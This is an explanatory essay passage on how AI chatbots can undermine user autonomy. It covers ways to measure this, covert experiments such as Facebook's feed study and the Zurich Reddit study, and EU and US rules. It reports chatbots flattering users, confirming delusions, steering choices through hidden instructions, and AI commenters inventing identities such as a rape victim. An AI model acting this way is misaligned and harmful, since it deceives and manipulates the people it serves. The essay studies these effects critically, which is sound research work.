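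Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, question whether even manipulation necessarily reduces autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people shed social expectations and reconsider their goals. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends and takes up triathlon training. She endorses these changes on reflection, yet the app seems to have too much power over her life. Klenk and Hancock conclude that she is both manipulated and autonomous. One could object that an app that openly does what its users want does not manipulate them. Klenk and Hancock also conclude that researchers who say a technology reduces autonomy should test for the reduction rather than infer it from the label "manipulative". This practical conclusion doesn't depend on the Cordula example.

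The philosopher Sarah Buss points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, but those who choose based on misleading information are less able to get what they want. When a biased adviser steers someone toward an inferior fitness tracker, the person still chooses, but the choice serves their aims poorly.

People may also lose autonomy without anyone wronging them. An algorithm might try thousands of notifications and keep those that bring users back, including some that would count as manipulative if a human had chosen them. The encyclopedia lists several ways to treat such cases, including saying that manipulation requires no intention and holding designers responsible for not taking enough care. An experiment on users can provide evidence about the loss, but investigators also need evidence of what the designers knew before they can establish who is to blame.

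### What each account of autonomy would have researchers measure

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish not to want it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted his view as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account, then revised it in response to objections. In his 1988 version, autonomy requires that people be able to ask whether they identify with their desires, but not that they actually identify with them.

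On John Christman's account, a desire is roughly a person's own if they would not reject the way it formed once they considered it. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, stresses that this acceptance does not count if it arose under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. Victims of indoctrination therefore do not make their desires their own merely by approving of their upbringing.

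Relational accounts add social conditions, such as having real alternatives, other people to consult and the freedom to leave. On the more demanding versions, people can endorse all their desires and still lack autonomy because they depend too heavily on someone else.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) concerns adaptive preferences, which change to fit what is available. The title refers to the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this kind of change from deliberately learning to be content with less, because it happens without the person's awareness.

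| Account | What matters | What an experiment could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Endorsing one's own desires | Whether people want to have the desire they now have |
| Dworkin's later view | The ability to question one's desires | Whether people still step back and consider alternatives |
| Christman | Accepting how a desire formed | Whether people object once they learn what produced it |
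| Relational accounts | Social conditions | Other confidants, other sources and the cost of leaving |
| Elster | Whether a preference adapted to limited options | Whether it changes back when the options return |

These measures can give different verdicts on the same finding:

- The shopper who picked a promoted book may be happy to want it, as Frankfurt's account requires, but reject the chatbot's disparagement of the alternatives, which matters on Christman's.
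- The analyst may fully endorse a method and still object that a coin flip determined which side the agent argued.
- The person who grew attached to a warm chatbot may welcome the attachment, while a relational theorist would ask whether they still have friends to confide in.
- The reader who stopped opening sources may have lost interest only because an AI summary made them harder to reach, which is the kind of change that concerned Elster.

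Elster's test is hard to apply to that reader. When researchers hid Google's AI summaries, people clicked on more outside sites. But they may have clicked because the answer was no longer on the results page, without regaining any interest in reading several sources. To tell the difference, researchers would have to leave the summary in place, make the sources equally easy to open, and see what people chose. If people still ignored the sources, they might have adapted to the summaries or simply learned that the summaries were good enough.

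### The disclosure test

Researchers could apply Christman's account directly in an experiment. They would randomly assign an influence, let people choose, tell them about the influence, and ask whether they stand by their choice. They would also need a comparison group that gets the same chance to reconsider without being told about the influence, because being asked again is enough to make some people change their minds.

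The table shows how this might apply to the analysts. The gap is how much more often they chose an option when the agent favoured it than when it leaned the other way. The starting gap is real, and the later figures are hypothetical.

| Stage | Gap between the leans |
|---|---|
| Original choice | 72 points |
| Second chance, influence not disclosed | 68 points |
| Second chance, influence disclosed | 50 points |

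Disclosure would reduce the influence from 68 points to 50. On a simple reading, analysts reject the 18 points once they learn about them and accept the remaining 50.

The e-book experiment nearly ran this test. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell only about 2 points more with the persuasive chatbots than with the one that merely listed a sponsored book first. That difference could easily be chance. Most of the influenced shoppers who had kept a book seem to have stood by it. But this result covers only the minority who had liked their book enough to turn down the dollar.

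Standing by a choice is also weak evidence of autonomy, because the influence may have changed the standards by which the person judges it. The short conversations about dilemmas moved people's values toward achievement and power. Someone who took a demanding job after such a conversation might approve of the choice because of the values the chatbot had just strengthened. Klenk and Hancock describe the general problem as a regress, in which we can ask what led a person to endorse a choice, then what led them to accept that, and so on. Nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required a satisfactory answer at every step.

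Researchers can reduce this problem by recording people's values beforehand and asking them to judge the choice by those values as well. They can also wait before asking, since the shift in values after the dilemmas had faded by the next task. But people's earlier values are not necessarily better. Someone who learns from a good argument that they have been neglecting their family should judge the job by the new standard.

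People also defend choices simply because they believe the choices were their own, as many participants did in the conjuring-trick surveys. An analyst who has spent an hour building on one definition of productivity has even more reason to defend it. Researchers could disclose the influence before people commit to a choice, but they would then be testing a less settled choice.

The opposite error is also possible. Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover manipulation feel "played", and some may abandon a good choice out of annoyance. In the analysts' case, researchers could estimate this reaction from decisions where the agent agreed with a view the analyst had already stated. The agent did not reverse those choices, so analysts who abandon them after disclosure are probably reacting to the disclosure itself.

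Disclosure also doesn't put people back where they would have been, because they still lack a fair description of the options the chatbot disparaged. A better test would be to give people the missing case for those options, then ask them separately whether they would keep their choice and whether they accept how they came to make it. The person whose bad habit disappeared might want to keep the change but object to how it happened.

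If telling people about an influence reduces its effect much more than just letting them choose again does, this is reasonable evidence that some of them had acted on something they would reject. If the effect persists, people may have accepted the influence, but their standards may also have changed, or they may be defending what they have already done.

### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

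Experiments like these use artificial tasks. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead looked for loss of autonomy in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their values, or their actions conflict with those values.

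The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince the person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. Under this definition, a chatbot can disempower someone through an honest factual error, so disempowerment is broader than manipulation. Deferring to someone else does not count as disempowerment, and losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values.

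Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments was less common. Severe potential for distorted actions, where users hand over many personal decisions, appeared in about 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

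At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. But small classification errors can greatly change estimates of rare events. If the classifier wrongly labeled 3 in every 10,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would produce a rate of 0.03%, about two-fifths of the reported figure. The researchers found that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a "severe" rating counts as agreement by that measure even when the human chose "moderate".

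Some conversations also showed signs that disempowerment had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action that conflicted with their values. Some of the users who took such actions had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot and then written things like "it wasn't me", but most users who adopted false beliefs continued to express them.

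The ratings fit this difference. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of regrettable actions got a much smaller share, partly because the researchers often identified those actions through the user's regret. A company therefore can't reliably tell from ratings whether a chatbot has misled someone, because people who still believe what it told them have no reason to complain.

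Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a type of reward model. They used it to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. Training a chatbot with such a model might not make the problem much worse, but it would not reliably fix it.

None of this shows how much autonomy the chatbot took away. Someone may arrive already convinced that the neighbours are spying on them and keep asking until the chatbot agrees. The transcript records the agreement, but not what the person would have believed after talking to a friend, reading an online forum or doing nothing. Users often sought this validation, and those in distress may be more likely to seek it and more likely to act rashly even without it. The researchers also saw each conversation separately,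 so they could not track how a user's beliefs changed.

Even regret is ambiguous evidence that a chatbot violated someone's autonomy. A person whose message led to a breakup may blame the chatbot's wording, even if they would have sent and regretted a similar message without it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound, since many people never return to report a regret. That would be right if the classifier made few false identifications, but such errors inflate the figures, as do regrets about bad outcomes.

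*Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, Anthropic's summary of the study, says severe potential means that a person's autonomous judgment is "fundamentally compromised". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the ratings describe only what might happen. A causal test would randomly vary how the chatbot responds in such conversations and measure users' beliefs and decisions weeks later. For example, the chatbot could ask some users about their priorities before giving an opinion.

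### Advice, deference and paternalism

People who ask a chatbot for guidance are not necessarily giving up their autonomy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought advice on what to do next in roughly 6% of a million sampled conversations. That is nearly 80 times the rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs, which a separate study measured over a different period. Advice can also widen someone's choices. A tenant who learns that a landlord cannot legally keep the deposit gains an option, even if they later forget where they learned it.

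Deferring to a better judge can be autonomous too. Patients defer to doctors, and a person might reasonably defer to a chatbot that knows more about tax rules than they do. Reath (1998) points out in *Normative dimensions of autonomy* that people can use critical reflection to take on binding obligations or affirm their attachments to others. Whether deference is autonomous depends on whether the person has good grounds for trusting the adviser and can withdraw that trust. A hidden instruction undermines both conditions because it gives the adviser an aim that the person never agreed to and cannot take into account.

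How much a person loses by deferring also depends on what they want to decide for themselves. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures even if an expert would do it better. Someone else may be glad to let an expert choose the furniture. Researchers who average across people will miss this difference unless they ask each person beforehand which decisions they want to make themselves.

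Protecting people from their own preferences can itself disrespect their autonomy, which is the usual objection to paternalism (interfering with people's choices for their own good). *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons. Both fail to respect people's agency, and both let outsiders who often lack important information choose for people who know their own lives. The objection applies both to a company that secretly steers its users and to one that overrides their requests because it thinks it knows what is good for them.

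Even the standards in the disempowerment study could encourage this. An answer that declined to give a moral opinion and referred users to their own values could count as non-disempowering, but someone who has thought carefully about a quarrel and wants a frank second opinion may find it evasive. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer. Experts can also be too quick to attribute other people's choices to manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sarah Skwire's warning that such claims can undermine the choices of people outside the elite.

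These objections are weaker against measures that leave the decision with the user. A chatbot can give its opinion, add the best case for the alternative, and let the user choose how much of this they want. A company that offers a tool like the social media limiter helps people act on their considered preferences without deciding what those preferences should be. But people can limit only the influences they know about, so someone else has to detect the unnoticed ones first.

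## Testing people without telling them

Researchers usually can't detect an influence that users miss without exposing some people to it, and warning those people can spoil the result. Someone who knows that a chatbot will argue about basic income may discount the argument or watch for it. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* quotes two psychologists who make the same point about misinformation research, saying that people's suspicions, motives and behaviour may change once they know that what they read might be misleading. But researchers who don't warn people are influencing them covertly, without giving them a chance to refuse.

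### Facebook's altered feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds to test whether emotions spread between friends through text alone. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments. One hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words, and the other hid some that contained negative words. Each time a person loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. Hidden posts stayed visible on the friend's own page. For the control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

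People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words they wrote and about 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used about 0.7 fewer negative words per 1,000 and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest effect was 0.02 SD. The experiment could detect such small effects because it had about 155,000 people per group, enough to reliably detect about 0.01 SD. The paper reports its smallest effect as 0.001 SD, but this is probably a misprint, since its test statistic implies about 0.01 (2 × 2.71/√310,044).

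Kramer and colleagues concluded that people caught their friends' emotions without being aware of it. However, they measured only the words people posted, not their emotions or awareness. A person whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact without feeling any different. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, so the change in the feed affected how much they chose to say.

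Nobody had asked these people whether they wanted to take part. According to the paper, they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. EPIC, an American privacy group, pointed out that the policy in force at the time did not mention research. Facebook added the word in May 2012, four months after the experiment. The company replied that users had consented under the policy whether or not it included the word (Vincent, 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*). Even if the policy had mentioned research, users would not have known about this experiment or been able to decline it.

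Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but the university's ethics review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In July 2014, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with human subjects. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

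### AI commenters on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used the forum to test how persuasive AI is, without telling its members or moderators. *How Far Did They Go* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments from the experiment that were later released. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783.

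For each post, AI models wrote sixteen candidate replies, another model picked one through a tournament, and the software posted it after a random delay. To tailor some replies to the person, the researchers had a model infer the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the model's instructions included the statement that these users had given informed consent, which was false. Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

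The researchers told the moderators about the study on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). That is a reason for hiding that an AI wrote the comments, but it does not justify inventing a rape victim. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the comments claimed some personal, professional or demographic identity, so the AI argued without one in more than half. The researchers could have instructed the AI never to claim an identity and still tested whether it persuaded people.

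The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, which would have meant asking the moderators for permission or running the study elsewhere. Its advice was not binding. The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the study only afterwards, and that the researchers were therefore responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that it was unclear whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

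The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university formally warned the principal investigator but said it had no control over publication. It added that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologized and decided not to publish. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the short write-up, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025). Outsiders can study the released comments, but these are not labeled with the model or experimental condition that produced them, so outsiders cannot check whether tailoring the replies made them more persuasive.

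Consent from the person who posted an opinion would not have covered the other members who read and answered the comments. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, argued that the study had harmed the forum itself, since members who suspect they are debating bots have less reason to take part. A debriefing cannot easily repair such harm. The moderators were the obvious people to ask on the community's behalf, and they said they gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand.

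Researchers can instead imitate the forum. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026), participants consented to evaluate an AI assistant for Reddit and then saw what they took to be a live discussion. The researchers had generated it in advance, and nothing participants typed reached Reddit. This design still deceives people, but only those who agreed to be in a study. Its weakness is that participants know they are being studied and may behave differently from people arguing about something they care about.

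### Objecting to the experiment or to the treatment

Facebook would probably have attracted less criticism if it had permanently hidden the same posts from everyone instead of hiding them from some people for a week. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues think this reaction is a mistake. In 2019 they published 16 studies in which nearly 6,000 people judged decisions such as how a hospital director should try to reduce infections. The director could print a safety checklist on doctors' badges, hang it on a poster, or randomly assign patients to one or the other to see which worked better. People often rated the random comparison as less appropriate than imposing either option on everyone, even though they had little objection to either option.

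If both options are acceptable and nobody knows which is better, imposing one without testing it means everyone may get the worse one without anyone finding out. This argument applies fairly well to Facebook. Its feed already left out most posts, and theories differed on whether friends' happiness makes us feel better or worse. Kramer and colleagues cite the idea that reading about other people's good news can be depressing. If that had been right, hiding positive posts would have done people good.

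The argument does not extend to a treatment that would be wrong to impose on everyone. Few people would accept a forum in which every reply came from an AI claiming an invented trauma, so assigning such replies at random does not make them acceptable. Other research suggests that the public judges experiments in a similar way. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people dislike a corporate experiment about as much as they dislike its worst condition. That conflicts with Meyer's finding of a special aversion to experiments themselves, but both findings predict that people would object to the Reddit study.

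The hardest case is a product that its maker expects to help many people and harm a few. Suppose a company suspects that a more flattering chatbot would lead one user in 1,000 into a serious mistake. Launching it to 100 million people would harm about 100,000 of them, while testing it on 10,000 would harm about ten. The test is far better than an untested launch, but worse for those ten than keeping the current version. The comparison with a launch therefore supports testing only if the company would otherwise have launched. A company that already expects the harm to outweigh the benefit should neither test the chatbot on users nor launch it.

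Researchers can often avoid the problem by reducing the influence they want to study instead of increasing it. If a chatbot already flatters people, they can make it franker for a random half of users and measure the difference. Nobody gets more flattery than before. The Facebook and Instagram deactivation trials likewise reduced people's use of the platforms.

### What consent and debriefing can repair

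Several safeguards let researchers hide a detail without hiding the whole study. The table compares their use in two trials described earlier, the one in which a chatbot secretly argued about basic income and Google DeepMind's trial of personalized chatbots.

| Safeguard | Main limit | Basic-income trial | DeepMind trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad advance consent | People don't know the topic or method | Warned of possible persuasive information | Joined a study without knowing which chatbot they had |
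| Debriefing | Comes after the influence | None reported | Revealed the purpose and each person's chatbot |
| Data withdrawal | Removes the record, not the effect | None reported | Offered to everyone, including those who left early |
| Stopping or intervening | Can miss harms that build up slowly | Instant alerts about unsafe exchanges | Researchers changed the chatbot after a pilot |
| Opt-in recruitment | Volunteers differ from other users | Paid volunteers from voter lists | Paid volunteers from an online panel |

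Broad consent lets people choose whether to be studied, which neither Facebook nor the Reddit researchers did. But it is a weak safeguard if the description is vague. "You may encounter persuasive information" could describe a single advertisement or eight weeks of arguments aimed at a participant's own opinions. Researchers could test whether their wording is fair by describing the full design to a separate group of similar people and asking whether they would take part. If most say no, the actual participants' consent means little.

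Debriefing matters most when a study might leave people with false or one-sided beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy received a corrective debriefing before leaving. That prevents researchers from measuring how long an uncorrected belief would last. In their earlier pilot, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot secretly defend social media, then kept surveying people for about nine weeks after removing the instruction. This let them measure persistence, but it left slanted beliefs uncorrected during that time. Researchers who want to measure persistence can at least set the date of the last survey in advance and debrief participants that day.

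The DeepMind trial debriefed participants more fully, and had more to disclose. Akbulut and colleagues presented the long survey at the start as an eligibility check, then used the answers to personalize one group's chatbot. They described a test of over-reliance as a test of creative thinking and offered a bonus for valid ideas, although everyone who finished received the full bonus. Afterwards they explained the study's aims, told people which chatbot they had used and let them request permanent deletion of their data, which at least one person did. A few withdrawals do little damage to a trial, but if many people in one group withdrew after the debriefing, the groups would no longer be comparable. Researchers should therefore report how many people withdrew from each group.

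Neither trial's paper describes a formal stopping rule, such as ending the study if distress in the treatment group rises past a set level, but both research teams watched for harm. In DeepMind's two-day pilot with 119 people, the chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion in conversations, and the researchers changed its instructions before the main trial. Velez and colleagues told their pilot chatbot to drop its advocacy if a user showed distress. Such measures protect individuals better than a rule based on group averages, since a serious harm to one participant in 500 would barely move an average. A stopping rule is more useful for gradual harms that don't show up in any single conversation. Checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, from 5% for one check to about 14% for five, but stopping a harmless study early is usually a less serious mistake than continuing a harmful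 one.

Opt-in panels could further reduce the conflict between consent and realism. People would agree to receive some undisclosed tests over the coming year, exclude subjects such as health or religion, and get a full account at the end. Volunteers who don't know which month contains a test would find it hard to stay suspicious all year. However, the sample would be less representative. Only about one in 1,100 of the people invited to the basic-income trial enrolled, and those who readily agree to hidden tests may also be unusually trusting of AI.

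Ethics review is supposed to weigh such choices, but its rigour varies. Yale and Columbia classed the basic-income trial as exempt, a category for research that American rules treat as low-risk. DeepMind used an internal committee chaired by independent academics. Companies often run ordinary product tests without comparable review, even when the tests use the same methods on far more people.

### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

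Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI. Jaidka and Ahmed summarize it as a ban on purposefully manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and impair informed decisions. The full text is narrower, because all of these conditions must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban therefore covers a shop that deploys a chatbot as well as the company that built it.
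2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. An image flashed too briefly to see would be subliminal. A chatbot's visible praise for a book would not be, though it could still be manipulative.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. Because an effect is enough, regulators need not prove that anyone wanted this result.
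4. It causes people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The fourth condition is a causal claim, which randomized experiments can test. The e-book experiment, for example, gives strong evidence that persuasion changed shoppers' choices. A case based on it would still fail on the fifth condition, because choosing the wrong novel is not a significant harm. A case against a chatbot that steered people into ruinous loans in the same way would be much stronger. The hidden arguments about basic income would be hard to prosecute because prosecutors could not tell from a small average shift in opinion which people, if any, made a different decision.

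The word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers systems that nobody designed to manipulate. A chatbot can learn to flatter from its users' ratings, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, and the company could say it hadn't intended this. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its assessment takes into account how severe and reversible it is and how many people it affects. A modest harm to each user could therefore count for more when a system reaches millions of people.

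National authorities can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and no authority had announced a fine under Article 5 by the end of that year.

The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A chatbot built for a university trial could qualify, but a commercial chatbot tested on its ordinary customers generally would not.

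### Who runs the long tests and who sees them

A ban does little good if nobody outside the company can check whether its conditions are met. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), part of the *Better Feeds* proposals, proposes that platforms design recommendations around what users want on reflection. It treats users' own settings as the best evidence of this, but because few people change them, platforms may also use surveys, predictions from those surveys, or small groups of users who deliberate at length. It recommends outside surveys of regret and loss of self-control to check the results.

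Regret is a poor test for unnoticed effects, because people cannot regret an influence they have not noticed. *Better Feeds* also proposes that platforms run long-term holdouts continuously and publish the combined results. These could reveal changes that users have not noticed, if the platforms measure more than usage.

Minnesota has adopted part of this approach. Its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act requires social media platforms to disclose product experiments on 1,000 or more users, including the results. In response to the Reddit study, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued that such transparency rules could protect the public from unethical research while supporting beneficial science. But the law leaves companies to choose which experiments they run and does not require year-long holdouts. It was also written for social media rather than chatbots.

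In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are services the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly EU users. The detailed rules adopted in 2025 list A/B test results as an example of such data, though researchers can request results only from tests that have already been run. A chatbot is covered only if it, or part of it, counts as such a service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it. If a designation covered only search, researchers might get data on which sources ChatGPT shows but not on how its personal advice affects people.

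Holdouts usually cost companies little revenue, though companies can object to the expense. If a feature raises revenue by 2%, withholding it from 1% of users costs about 0.02% of the total. Holding back a whole chatbot model could cost much more, so a rule could require holdouts only for particular features.

The privacy objection is stronger for chatbots than for feeds, because people tell chatbots about medical problems, quarrels and secrets. Publishing average differences between large groups reveals very little about any one person. Linking someone's conversations to their survey answers is riskier, and researchers who need to do so could work inside a secure system that releases only totals. A description of a test can also reveal trade secrets, such as what a company plans to launch. Article 40 lets a platform ask regulators to amend a data request on these grounds, but the platform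 must propose another way to provide suitable data. Delaying publication by some months would also protect most launch plans.

Publication rules alone could lead companies to study their products' effects less carefully. Facebook drew criticism for an experiment it chose to publish, and a company that wants to avoid similar criticism can keep its results private or not measure well-being at all. Requiring companies to run holdouts would remove the second option, but it would also mean more experiments on people who do not know which group they are in. A public register could list each long-running test, what it measures and when the results will appear, and let users opt out of all such tests before the company assigns them to groups. Users would then know that they might be in an experiment, but not what to watch for.
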